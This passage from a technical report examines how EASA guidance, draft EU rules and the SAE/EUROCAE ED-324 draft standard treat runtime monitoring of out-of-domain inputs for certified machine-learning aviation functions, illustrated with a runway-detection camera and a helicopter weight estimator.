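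This method does not work within a single landing approach. Brightness hardly changes in three minutes, so all 1,800 images might have values between 150 and 160, while the ODD's distribution stretches from 40 to 220. A statistical test that treats the images as independent would find a large mismatch on every normal landing. One approach is close to a single draw from the distribution of approaches, however many images it contains. The comparison makes sense only over many flights, so it cannot warn a pilot during an approach.

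The single-input reading therefore fits EXP-05 better if the purpose is to warn someone during the flight. EASA also covers the comparison over many flights elsewhere. It told Halldale that organisations would use continuous in-service monitoring to detect deviations in performance and emerging risks. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect and manage "data drift" (a gradual change in the data a system receives) after deployment. But the wording of EXP-05 does not exclude the run-of-inputs reading, so an applicant should agree the interpretation with EASA before fixing the design.

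Taken together, DA-02 and EXP-05 can lead to four different checks:

| Check | Reference | Example of what it can catch | When the result is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Limits in the ODD | Approach at dusk | During the approach |
| Distribution, single input | Frequencies in the ODD | Rare pairing of a steep approach and a bright image | During the approach |
| Distribution, run of inputs | Frequencies in the ODD | Fleet that flies mostly in dim light | After many flights |
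| OoD detection | Training data | Permitted glide slope with hardly any training images | During the approach |

If the training data follow the ODD's distribution exactly, the single-input distribution check and the OoD check are nearly equivalent. They differ when the applicant collects too few examples of something the ODD treats as common, or when the ODD lacks a parameter, as in the snow case.

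### What performance is guaranteed

The boundaries in EXP-05 are those within which the constituent's performance is "guaranteed". EASA does not define "guaranteed" there, and how much is left for the monitor to do depends on its meaning.

A guarantee can hardly mean that the model is right on every input, because learned models make errors inside their domains too. A more realistic meaning is a limit on the average error rate over the ODD. Hoeffding's inequality, introduced earlier for test results, gives the margin of error $\varepsilon$ for $n$ independent test images and a chance $\delta$ of being wrong:

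$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With $\delta = 0.001$, the 10,000 test images from the earlier example give a margin of two percentage points. But if only 200 of them show steep approaches in dim light, the margin for those conditions is almost 14 points. The applicant can truthfully state a tight limit for the ODD as a whole while knowing very little about some parts of it.

An average error rate also holds only for one mix of conditions. In the earlier fleet example, it tripled even though every image stayed within range. If "guaranteed" refers to the average, a range check cannot show that the guarantee still applies. That is a good reason for EASA to have added "distribution".

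The strictest useful meaning is a limit for every part of the ODD, but this takes a lot of data. In the earlier coverage example, a two-point margin in each of the 625 boxes would need about 9,500 independent images per box, or nearly six million in total.

There is a cheaper option for parameters that the monitor can measure. The applicant can state the error rate for each band and guarantee only the worst. If band $k$ has error rate $e_k$ and makes up a share $w_k$ of the inputs, the overall rate is

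$$e = \sum_k w_k e_k \le \max_k e_k$$

In the fleet example, the worst band is dim light at 4%, so no mix of images can raise the rate above 4%. A range check on brightness then supports the guarantee, and the operator doesn't need to monitor the mix. However, the guaranteed rate is 4% instead of the tested average of 0.85%, which may be too weak for the safety assessment. The argument also assumes that the images within each band resemble the tested ones. Images of a snowy morning in the bright band would break that assumption, so OoD detection is still needed.

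### Outputs and confidence

Under EXP-06 and EXP-07, the applicant monitors the constituent's outputs to address wrong answers that the model gives inside its domain.

Under EXP-06, EASA asks for a check that the outputs are within specified performance boundaries. Most functions can't check this directly. During an approach, for example, the system has no true runway position to compare its output with, so it can't measure its own error. It can, however, check whether an output is plausible. At 140 knots an aircraft travels about 7 metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, so if the calculated position jumps by 100 metres, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The four corners of the runway must also form a shape that a flat rectangle could have when seen from the air.

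Plausibility checks miss errors that are consistent over time. If the model mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, the corners have a reasonable shape and the calculated position moves smoothly. The inputs may also be inside the ODD. Detecting this error requires independent information, such as a satellite position and a map of the airport. An applicant who calls the plausibility check "performance monitoring" should state which errors it can't detect.

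Under EXP-07, the model or a separate calculation estimates how uncertain each output is, and the system checks this estimate of confidence against a specified level. The applicant has to choose a quantity in which that level always means the same thing. Suppose the camera shows a 45-metre-wide runway as 16 pixels wide from 3 nautical miles and 97 pixels wide from half a mile. If the system works out its distance from the apparent width, an error of one pixel shifts the result by about 6%, or 340 metres, at 3 miles and about 1%, or 10 metres, at half a mile. A fixed limit of one pixel would therefore permit a much larger position error far from the runway than close to it. The applicant would do better to convert the uncertainty into metres and set a limit for each distance.

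A confidence check cannot replace the check on inputs. Developers can compare the model's confidence with its actual errors only on data they have, and a neural network may report high confidence on an image unlike any in that data. The input check shows the pilot whether there is test evidence for the current conditions, and no one can rely on the confidence estimate without that evidence.

### Exposure in the safety assessment

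EASA brings the domain into the safety assessment in MOC SA-01-3, which covers exposure to data outside the OD or the ODD. This exposure depends on where and when operators fly, so it is not a property of the model or the monitor.

A simple calculation shows how exposure affects the demands on a monitor. Let $q$ be the share of approaches on which conditions leave the domain, $m$ the probability that the monitor misses this for the whole approach, and $h$ the probability that an undetected departure leads to the failure condition. The rate of such failures per approach is

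$$P = q\,m\,h$$

The limit for a "major" failure is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. If there is one approach per hour, one approach in 500 leaves the domain, and half of the undetected departures end in the failure condition, then $qh$ is 1 in 1,000 and the monitor may miss at most 1% of departures. If the applicant prohibits use of the function around sunset and this reduces departures to one approach in 5,000, the monitor may miss ten times that share, or 10%. In a real assessment, errors inside the domain would count toward the same limit, and the applicant would have to justify the estimate of $q$ with weather and traffic records from before the function entered service.

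A night approach is outside both the OD and the ODD, and with good procedures it should be rare. Every normal approach, however, passes through the stretch between 5 and 3 miles, which is inside the OD but outside the ODD, so $q$ is 1 for that stretch. An applicant who treated every departure from the ODD as unusual would leave the most frequent one out of the assessment.

### How the demands vary with risk

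EASA's chapter on proportionality has a table showing how strictly each objective applies, depending on the system's assurance level and AI level. The scheme resembles the one in DO-178C. At higher levels, the applicant may have to satisfy an objective with independence, which means that someone other than the developer does the checking. At lower levels, the applicant may only have to satisfy it, or may be free to decide whether to apply it. Information security objectives have an additional scheme.

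An applicant reads the EXP-05 row in the column for the assurance level that the safety assessment assigned. The columns for levels A and B are of little use while EASA excludes those levels. The runway function belongs at level C. In 2026, EASA added that the assurance effort should also match the degree of reliance on the system. For example, a pilot who glances at the runway display as a cross-check relies on it less than one who follows it while descending through haze.

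A higher level can make the checking more independent, but this scheme does not supply the missing numbers, such as a detection rate for "ability to monitor". Two applicants at level C could satisfy EXP-05 with monitors of very different quality, unless the safety assessment sets a common standard.

The levels may also restrict how the applicant builds the monitor. Many detection methods use unsupervised learning, which EASA will at first accept only at level D. If EASA treats a learned monitor as an ML constituent itself, the applicant could not use an unsupervised one to meet a level C requirement. The applicant would then need a conventional check for whatever the safety assessment depends on, and could add the learned method to it.

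Most early applicants will probably work at Level 1. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 or Level 3A systems before 2035.

### From Issue 1 to Issue 2

EASA published the first issue of the concept paper in December 2021, after a ten-week public consultation that spring. EASA presented it as a baseline for Level 1, to be extended later to Levels 2 and 3. At Level 1, a monitor's alarm always goes to a person who is already carrying out the task. At Level 2 the system can act by itself, so designers also have to decide what it does with an action already under way when the alarm comes.

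The proposed Issue 2 of 2023 added Level 2 but still covered only supervised learning. EASA planned to add unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) in the next release. The final Issue 2 of March 2024 added only unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning followed in the proposed Issue 3 of June 2026.

Going by the tables of contents, the chapter on learning assurance grew from about 26 pages in the proposal for Issue 2 to 38 in the final text, and the one on human factors from about 21 to 35. The two parts on explainability together grew only from about 15 pages to 16. Length is a crude measure of attention. EASA developed its guidance on data, training and cooperation between people and AI much further, but the final version still had no MOC for monitoring inputs.

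EASA may not publish another concept paper to fill that gap, since it describes Issue 3 as the last one foreseen in its current AI roadmap. Issue 3 also extends the guidance to Level 3, which makes the gap more serious because some Level 3 operations have no human present to judge whether an alarm is credible. A method that EASA accepts for EXP-05 will have to come from the final Issue 3, the formal rules, an industry standard or an agreement in an individual project. In the meantime, following the concept paper does not guarantee approval, because EASA gives no warranty that the information in it is sufficient.

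### The draft rules of November 2025

NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step from a concept paper towards formal rules. EASA's consultation list shows two parts. Part A is an explanatory note, and Part B contains the proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness (DS.AI), with their acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and guidance material (GM).

These three kinds of text would have different effects on a monitoring clause:

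- As a detailed specification, it would be part of what the applicant has to show once the specification applies to the project.
- As an AMC, it would leave the applicant free to propose another method.
- As GM, it would help in interpreting the other two without adding a demand.

EASA's public summaries of the proposal do not assign the duty in EXP-05 to any of these levels, but they do show that the subject remains. Halldale quotes EASA as saying the proposals address "behaviour when exposed to data outside the intended operational domain", together with unintended behaviour, uncertain results and changes in performance over time. Organisations would have to define the operational domain of each AI system and ensure that the training, validation and test data represent it. They would also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records.

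Measurable indicators could supply part of what EXP-05 lacks. If an applicant had to define one for the monitor, it would put a number on "ability", although the applicant would choose that number. However, the summaries do not specifically extend this duty to monitors. They also refer to the operational domain without distinguishing it from the more detailed ODD. A rule that covered only the operational domain would leave finer checks, such as the runway function's brightness limits, to lower-level material.

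EASA is unlikely to prescribe a detection method in the specifications. The regulatory affairs team of CAE, a training and simulation company, told Halldale that the proposed requirements are high-level and independent of technology. Applicants could therefore use better methods as they appear, but they would have to persuade EASA that their chosen method is good enough.

EASA told Halldale that the proposal keeps two restrictions from the concept papers. Systems may not learn during operation in certified environments, and EASA will initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be. If service records show that the runway model fails in snow, the developers must retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. Until then, the operator can only avoid snow or rely on a monitor that detects it.

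An objective's place or wording may change on the way into the rules. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show how EASA sorted the concept paper's ethics objectives against the EU's AI Act. EASA kept some of them unchanged and moved the content of others to human factors or explainability. The slides don't include a similar comparison for the monitoring objectives.

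### The link to the AI Act

EASA presents the proposal as its response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which sets out the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 108 of the Act amended the EU's basic aviation regulation so that aviation rulemakers take these requirements into account. Aircraft makers therefore meet the requirements mainly by following EASA's rules.

The requirements include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. None of them mentions an ODD monitor, but one would help meet several of them. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to monitor its operation and detect anomalies. Without an alarm, a pilot shown four plausible runway corners can't tell that the model was never trained on images with a low sun behind the runway. Recording the alarms would also help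 meet the requirements for record-keeping and risk management. These benefits are a reason to include the monitor in the aviation rules, though the Act leaves EASA free to achieve the same aims by other means.

The legal basis may change. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposes amending the AI Act and the basic aviation regulation to make the AI Act simpler to apply. Anyone tracing a clause in DS.AI to its legal source should check the current version of both laws.

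### Where the rulemaking stands

According to EASA, the comment period for NPA 2025-07 ran from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026, a month longer than the three months that AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported at the launch.

The consultation covers only the general framework and its generic AMC and GM. EASA told Halldale that a second NPA would link the framework to the existing aviation regulations.

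That link matters for the runway function because without it no aviation regulation specifies when an applicant must apply the general demands in DS.AI. The regulations that EASA intends to amend include those on initial airworthiness (the approval of new designs), air operations and aircrew. Changes to the airworthiness rules could make a monitor part of the aircraft's approval. Changes to the operating and crew rules could affect how pilots must respond when the monitor raises an alarm, and what they must practise beforehand.

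AIN reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not list it at the end of May. In September, EASA described its recent AI work to the Asia-Pacific authorities and listed only NPA 2025-07, which is consistent with Ryan's report from the same month. Those September accounts are the latest public evidence on the schedule as of December 2026. A delay into 2027 would still fall within the roadmap's consolidation phase, which Waller dates from 2024 to 2027.

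An applicant starting work now therefore has to design the monitor against Issue 2 while the rules are still in draft. The safest preparation is to write separate requirements for the range check, the distribution check and OoD detection, each with its own figures and reference data. If EASA later adopts a stricter reading of one of them, the applicant can change that check without revising the other two.

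## What the SAE and EUROCAE committee asks

EASA did not specify a method for monitoring inputs under EXP-05, but an industry standard could. SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 have been working on one, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019, but it was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. What is publicly known about its contents comes from the committee's presentations and from engineers who have tried out successive drafts. These sources describe in some detail how an applicant should define the ODD, but none describes an objective requiring the applicant to monitor it.

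### The statement of concerns and the taxonomy

Besides reviewing existing standards, the committee's 2021 statement of concerns, AIR6988/ER-022, surveys AI techniques, proposes use cases and sets out a staged plan for a new standard, according to AINonline (2021). The scope note in EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) limits both the report and the planned standard to offline learning. The committee deferred systems that learn in service until after the standard is published.

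The most useful free summary of the concerns is *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. One of the difficulties it traces to AIR6988/ER-022 and an earlier industry study is demonstrating acceptable performance on data outside the training distribution. A developer could show that the model performs acceptably on such data or make sure that nobody uses its output for them, and only the second response calls for a monitor.

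Their fuller list of the joint report's concerns has no separate entry for unfamiliar inputs. The closest entries are that gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour, and that conventional testing is less likely to reveal it. Monitoring appears once, under integration, where the concern is that a learned function's outputs carry statistical uncertainty and the conventional systems around it have to allow for that in several areas, including operational monitoring. The list gives no detection method or performance level for a monitor.

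The 2024 taxonomy, AIR6987/ER-027, classifies AI techniques in 25 pages. SAE International rules out using it as guidance, objectives or safety considerations. It could still matter to a monitoring team, because the first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning. The applicant and the authority therefore have to agree on which family of techniques a detection method belongs to before they discuss whether it is allowed.

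### A standard still in draft

The committee originally hoped to publish its standard in mid-2023. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) presented the core of the standard, then called AS6983. It also compared seven existing standards and guidelines, including EASA's concept paper, with the committee's list of learning assurance objectives. Only three covered more than half of the list. A document with low coverage differs from the planned standard but isn't necessarily weak, because the list was the committee's own.

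By 2024, the expected date for a first public version had moved to the second quarter of 2025 (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, 2024). In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE presented Draft 7 at a meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and gave June 2026 as the target. They were still working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's public consultation had just opened, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026.

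In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives the same status and date as of 2 October. There was no sign of publication by early December. Three earlier target dates had already been missed, so an applicant would be unwise to plan a project around this one.

The standard is targeted for the end of 2026, but EUROCAE's page gives 30 June 2027 as the target for the use cases and supporting information. Applicants may therefore have the standard for half a year without its worked examples. Separate reports on human factors and information security are also targeted for the end of 2026.

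### From system requirements to the installed function

The committee adds a layer for learned functions between the existing standard for whole systems, ARP4754B, and those for individual software and hardware items, DO-178C and DO-254. Engineers draw the resulting process as a W, or two Vs joined together. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the first V as covering design and validation, and the second as covering implementation and verification on the target hardware.

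The new layer covers the ML constituent, which Draft 7 treats as a single entity for assurance. A constituent may contain several items or form part of one. For the runway function, a team could therefore develop a range check as its own software item, alongside the model in the same constituent.

The process starts at the system level, where experts in the operation define the environment in which the system should work and the safety assessment classifies its failures. If this leads to a level above C, the applicant cannot use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

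Next, the applicant writes the requirements for the constituent and refines the system's domain into the constituent's ODD. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked through this step for a runway detector in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, using their own interpretation of the workflow before the public consultation. They and Belcaid's team also call the system's domain an ODD, whereas EASA would call it an OD. The applicant has to justify how each system condition, such as weather, translates into image properties, and check what the translation implies for the system.

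Restrictions can also pass from the machine-learning function up to the system level. An object detector alone can hardly pick the right one of two parallel runways, so Cappi and colleagues limited the function to approaches where the aircraft is in the approach cone of only one runway. They then had to send that limit back to the system level for negotiation, because it rules out operations that the system's designers may have wanted. The limit also affects the monitor, which could check for a parallel runway more easily in an airport database than in the image.

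As Cappi and colleagues interpret the drafts, characterising the ODD leads to data quality requirements, such as completeness, representativeness and accuracy. The required distribution of a parameter can depend on location, since the weather in Toulouse differs from that in Montreal.

Belcaid and colleagues applied such a requirement when they followed an interim draft to develop a camera system that detects intruding drones. Their ODD specified that drones should appear uniformly across the image, but 70% of those in the initial dataset were in a narrow area at the centre. A range check would have accepted a drone near the edge, even though the model had little training there. The team created new images by shifting the drones to random positions and varying the backgrounds and brightness, which made the dataset more than three times larger. This corrected the positions, but the new images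 reused the same drones, so the larger dataset contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

The developers next design and train the model and verify it against the constituent's requirements. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) set such requirements when they applied the 2025 consultation draft in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*. Helicopters have no sensor for their own weight, so the model estimates it during take-off from flight data. The average error on the test data must stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, or 300 kg for a ten-tonne helicopter. The average error over the whole ODD must also be within 5% of the value measured in the test, with a probability of at least 99%.

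That second requirement determines how much test data the team needs. If $m$ is the mean size of the errors and $s$ their standard deviation, the usual normal approximation gives

$$n \ge \left(\frac{2.58\,s}{0.05\,m}\right)^2$$

If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, $s$ is about $0.76\,m$, so $n$ is about 1,500 independent take-offs. The test data must also be a fair sample of the ODD, as with the runway images.

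In the second V, software engineers turn the trained model into code for the aircraft's computer. They have to preserve its performance, and Valot and colleagues chose the strictest criterion, that the installed model must give exactly the same output as the trained one. They found it unclear how the constituent's requirements should connect to DO-178C, so they treated those requirements as the software's high-level requirements. If other applicants do the same, a requirement for an ODD monitor becomes an ordinary software requirement and is tested like any other.

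During integration, the work returns to the system level. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers have to assess an implemented model's fidelity to the trained one in the complete software or system, because examining items separately cannot confirm it. A monitor needs the same assessment, since one that works on stored images may receive images late or in a different format once it is connected to the camera.

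### Where the monitor fits in

In the helicopter example, the monitor is part of the constituent. The model receives 14 flight parameters at 25 moments half a second apart, so each input has 350 numbers. Every parameter has a lower and an upper limit. The constituent must mark its output as valid when the input is inside the ODD and as invalid otherwise. The developers define the ODD's boundary with rules that may combine parameters, so the rules can express conditional limits, which the DLR table discussed earlier under ODD formats could not.

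Valot and colleagues call this a derived requirement, which in avionics means one that arises from a design decision and does not trace directly to a requirement at the level above. The developers may narrow the ODD where they lack data or where the model performs badly, and the system must then not use estimates in the part they removed. Derived requirements go back to the safety assessment because nobody considered them when writing the system's requirements. In the runway example, limiting the model to the last 3 miles would create a derived requirement that the output be invalid beyond that distance.

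So in the one worked case that uses the consultation draft, characterising the ODD is an activity in the process, while the monitor follows from the design. This matches the committee's early plans, which placed monitoring among the system considerations, alongside architectural safeguards such as a safety net. The final text could still include a monitoring objective, since the committee can add one until it publishes, so applicants should check the published version.

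Restricting where a system is used can also keep it inside its domain, without a monitor. Distant aeroplanes can look like drones to the surveillance camera. Belcaid and colleagues treat these aeroplanes as outliers and suggest making them rare by forbidding installation near airports. An airline could similarly ban the use of the runway function at airports with parallel runways. Such bans work for conditions known before the flight, but not for a low sun or a dirty lens.

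Carmakers have a more explicit duty. According to Cappi and colleagues, ISO 34503 makes designers responsible for ensuring that an automated driving system operates only within its ODD and is deactivated outside it. They cite the standard as useful for describing aviation domains. An applicant who borrows its format could reasonably adopt this duty too, since it fits EXP-05 better than a definition alone does.

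The helicopter requirement is easy to test because the inputs are numbers and the boundary is a set of rules. Apart from sensor errors, the check can be exactly right about every listed parameter. A camera function is harder to test because a condition such as "markings visible" needs a detector that will sometimes be wrong. The underlying difficulty, according to Dario and colleagues, is that limits that make sense for the system do not always match limits in the data the model receives.

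Valot and colleagues also include a detector for out-of-distribution data, but they place it outside the constituent and specify no requirements for it. The detector is itself a learned model, trained without labels, and ED-324 does not cover unsupervised learning. The standard therefore provides no method for the harder half of the monitoring. As with EASA's initial limits on unsupervised learning, the applicant may have to rely on the rule-based check for anything that affects safety.

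### The committee's approach beside EASA's

The table compares EASA's Issue 2 with the drafts of ARP6983/ED-324. The drafts differ from one another, so each committee entry includes the draft's version.

| | EASA, Issue 2 (March 2024) | SAE and EUROCAE, drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI Levels 1 and 2, with supervised or unsupervised learning; covers human factors and information security | Frozen supervised models up to level C; excludes human factors and information security (Draft 7, 2025) |
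| Definition of the ODD | Conditions under which the constituent is designed to function as intended, with ranges and distributions | Foreseeable conditions under which the constituent is expected to work, refined from the system's domain (interim draft, 2024) |
| Duty to monitor | Objective EXP-05 | Derived requirement in the helicopter example (consultation draft, 2025) |
| Method | Left to the applicant | Rules on input values in the same example; unsupervised methods out of scope (consultation draft, 2025) |
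| Evidence | No means of compliance for the check on inputs | Constituent requirements verified by test, with rigour that depends on the safety effect (Draft 7 and consultation draft, 2025) |

The EASA and committee definitions of the ODD both derive from SAE's standard J3016, which introduced the term for road vehicles and applies it to a driving automation system or feature. EASA adapted the wording but applied it to the ML constituent, and the committee's drafts also give the constituent its own domain. The word "foreseeable" in the committee's definition may make a difference. Cappi and colleagues conclude from it that an applicant has to consider abnormal data as well as normal operation, because the system must behave safely in every foreseeable situation. On that reading, an applicant who has no plan for a night approach has not finished characterising the domain.

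The difference in scope also affects monitoring. EASA treats the alarm as information for the user, but the committee has moved human factors to a separate report, so the first issue of the standard will not specify how to tell a pilot that an output is invalid. An applicant could follow the standard, produce a correct validity flag, and still need to do more work on the display to satisfy EASA.

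Committee members have at least compared the draft with the concept paper. One episode of EUROCAE's video series *AI in Aviation* (2025) covers traceability between them, with Françoise Triboulet of EASA among the speakers. The tensor accelerator paper says authorities are expected to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, and that applying it will then ensure compliance. The second claim is too optimistic for the monitor, because authorities can recognise a standard for some objectives and set extra conditions for others, and the applicant would need another way to meet any objective the standard doesn't cover.

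### Common ground between EASA and the FAA

A single standard is most useful if both European and US authorities accept it. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare EASA with the FAA and find that they agree on the problem. Both endorse the committee's statement of concerns, both begin with models that do not change in service, and neither treats being part of a larger system as a reason to lower a learned part's assurance level. Many of the committee's main concepts, including the ML constituent and learning assurance, match EASA's.

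EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to projects, while the FAA starts from projects and settles new questions with each applicant in an Issue Paper, which resembles EASA's Certification Review Item. The FAA's first notable case was a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruise altitudes to the pilot. The function uses a small neural network in place of a slower calculation, and it is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

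Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list a runtime monitor among this evidence. If the system had no monitor, the case shows that an authority may accept a defined ODD without one where a wrong answer does little harm. It would be a poor precedent for the runway function, where the pilot has less time to notice an error and the consequences could be worse.

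Both authorities also have reservations about ED-324. EASA worries that it will arrive too late for the rulemaking behind NPA 2025-07, and the latest delay seems to justify that worry. It also wants the standard to keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft, keep its full technical scope, and reflect practice across the industry. None of these conditions concerns monitoring.

The FAA thinks the standard emphasises the development process too much and the evaluation of the finished model too little. It has therefore described characteristics that an applicant should turn into requirements and demonstrate on the deployed system, such as expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. It counts a model's output as intended behaviour for inputs inside the ODD and as unintended behaviour for inputs outside it.

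That definition gives an applicant a good argument for a monitor even where no rule requires one. If every answer outside the ODD is unintended behaviour, the applicant has to show either that inputs outside the ODD will not occur or that the system will not use the answers to them. A monitor would also fit the FAA's emphasis on the deployed system, because its rates of missed detections and false alarms can be measured on the finished product. A record of how carefully a team developed the monitor is weak evidence of either rate.

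Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to recognise the standard once it is published, run joint pilot projects, and make more use of the existing agreement under which the EU and the United States accept each other's findings. Their employers would benefit, since duplicate approvals are expensive, but the argument is sound because aircraft cross borders, and preparing two sets of evidence for one model would raise costs more than it would improve safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to develop modular learned components that can meet the stricter authority's requirements on each point until the two authorities agree. For an ODD monitor, that means meeting EXP-05 for EASA and measuring both error rates on the installed system for the FAA.

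## Choosing a way to detect inputs outside the domain

Neither EASA nor the joint committee prescribes a method for detecting inputs outside the ODD. EASA's closest guidance is MOC SA-01-3, which covers exposure to data outside the domain. EASA expects monitoring to be relatively simple when each input consists of a few values, such as sensor readings, and much harder when the inputs are images. For images, it says only that techniques such as an OoD discriminator "could be envisaged". A discriminator is a function that judges whether an input resembles the training data.

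The choice depends mostly on what the aircraft can observe in flight. The methods fall into five families, and a camera function will need several of them.

| Check | What it observes | What it misses | Part of EXP-05 it could satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range and combination rules | Measured parameters | Anything without a sensor | Range |
| Image properties | Brightness, contrast, blur | What the image shows | Range |
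| Condition estimators | A named condition, such as fog | Conditions that nobody named | Range, within the estimator's accuracy |
| Discriminators | The whole image, or the model's scores or internal features | Unfamiliar images with familiar scores or features | Distribution, single input |
| Statistical tests | Records of many flights | A single departure | Distribution, run of inputs |

The discriminator in the fourth row compares an input with the training set, so it directly addresses the OoD entry in DA-02. It addresses EXP-05 only if the training set follows the distribution in the ODD.

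### Measured parameters

A range check needs a source independent of the model for each parameter. The runway model's output yields a distance and a glide slope, but a monitor that used them would depend on the function it is supposed to check. If the model mistook a motorway for the runway, the resulting distance could easily be within limits.

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system, very similar to the running example, that Daedalean built and flew in a joint project with the FAA. Its monitor uses a rough position from satellite navigation and inertial sensors to check that the aircraft is within the permitted approach volume. Comparing that position with a runway database also shows whether a runway could be in view.

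Sensor errors reduce the usable domain. Suppose the measured glide slope has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1°, which is what an altitude error of 5 metres causes at 1.5 miles. To miss at most 1% of approaches just above the ODD's upper limit of 3.5°, the monitor has to raise an alarm at

$$3.5° - 2.33\,\sigma \approx 3.27°$$

But the OD permits approaches up to 3.3°. On an approach at exactly 3.3°, a single measurement would exceed the alarm level about 63% of the time. A sensor twice as accurate would allow an alarm level of 3.38° and reduce that rate to about 5%. The applicant should do this calculation before fixing the ODD, because widening the ODD and adding training data to match may be cheaper than buying a better sensor.

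Rules can also cover combinations of parameters, such as the higher brightness limit for distant runways. Rules work well for a handful of parameters, but with more, people overlook dependencies between them. A region calculated from recorded data, like the one by Christensen and colleagues, can help the experts find these dependencies.

### Properties computed from the image

Some ODD parameters describe the image itself, and ordinary software can calculate them for every frame. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, define three. One is brightness, as in the ODD table. Contrast is the standard deviation of the grey levels, and entropy measures how varied they are. If a fraction $p_k$ of the pixels has grey level $k$, the entropy is

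$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. Balduzzi and colleagues add a measure of sharpness, which falls when vibration blurs the image.

If the applicant takes the limits from the ODD, the result is an ODD check. If the applicant takes them from the values measured on the development images, the result is a simple OoD check. The same code can run both checks with two sets of limits.

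An average over the whole image can hide a problem in the part that matters. Suppose the runway fills 2% of the image and glare raises its brightness to 250, while the rest stays at 110. The average rises only to about 113, well within the permitted range of 40 to 220, although the runway is almost white. Cima and colleagues recommend calculating such properties on parts of the image as well. For the runway function, the obvious choice is the area around the runway's expected position, which the monitor can calculate from the satellite position and the database.

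These properties carry little information about what an image shows. A motorway or a snow-covered runway can have the same brightness, contrast and entropy as a runway with visible markings. Low sharpness is also ambiguous because both fog and vibration cause it, and an engineer who reads the records will need to know which one did, even if the pilot may not.

### Conditions that no sensor reports

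Most aircraft have no sensor to detect fog along the line of sight or snow over the markings. The easiest remedy is to check the weather and runway condition reports that airports publish, so that an operator can decide not to use the function before the approach begins. But a weather report describes the airport at one moment, and fog can form on the approach path afterwards.

The developers can also train a second model to estimate the condition from the image. This requires labelled images from both sides of the limit, some of which are hard to obtain. Few crews will fly repeated approaches in fog that the function is not meant for, so the developers may have to add artificial fog to images, as Dario and colleagues did. If they do, they also need to test the estimator on real fog.

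Because a fog estimator learns from labels, it could follow the same approval path as the runway model. A detector trained without labels could not, given the limits on unsupervised learning. However, the estimator is also a learned function with its own ODD, and if it uses the same camera as the runway model, a dirty lens may disable both.

Several estimators together can catch more than each one separately. *Out of Distribution Detection With Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, 2024) combines learned detectors for individual concepts with logical constraints, and rejects an input when the detected concepts violate those constraints. For the runway function, one constraint might be that a runway half a mile away in clear air must have visible markings. If the estimators detect a runway at that distance and clear air but no markings, the monitor raises an alarm. That would catch the snowy morning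 even though the ODD has no parameter for snow, but only because somebody thought to build a detector for markings.

### The discriminator in the EASA and Daedalean reports

For the discriminator, EASA's concept paper refers readers to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), a 2020 report that EASA compiled with Daedalean and that studied a visual landing system. The second report, by Cima and colleagues, examines a camera system that detects other aircraft. It comes from a project that ended in 2021, and its current public version dates from 2024.

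The first report offered two ways to check that inputs come from the right distribution: listing explicit operating parameters, or building a "distribution discriminator" that meets requirements set in advance. Cima and colleagues consider the discriminator more powerful and less subject to human bias, but harder to interpret. They also note that the first report's requirements and means of verification don't depend on the technique. An applicant who follows EASA's reference therefore has a framework for judging a discriminator, but still has to choose the algorithm.

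The second report explains the mathematical difficulty. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. The images that a camera could actually take within the permitted conditions occupy a tiny part of that space, and nobody can write down its shape. Many statistical methods that work well on a few numbers fail on so many. Cima and colleagues therefore reduce each image to a shorter list of numbers with a function $\pi$ and compare the lists. If the inputs $D$ are independent draws from the intended distribution $X$, then

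$$D \sim X \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(D) \sim \pi(X)$$

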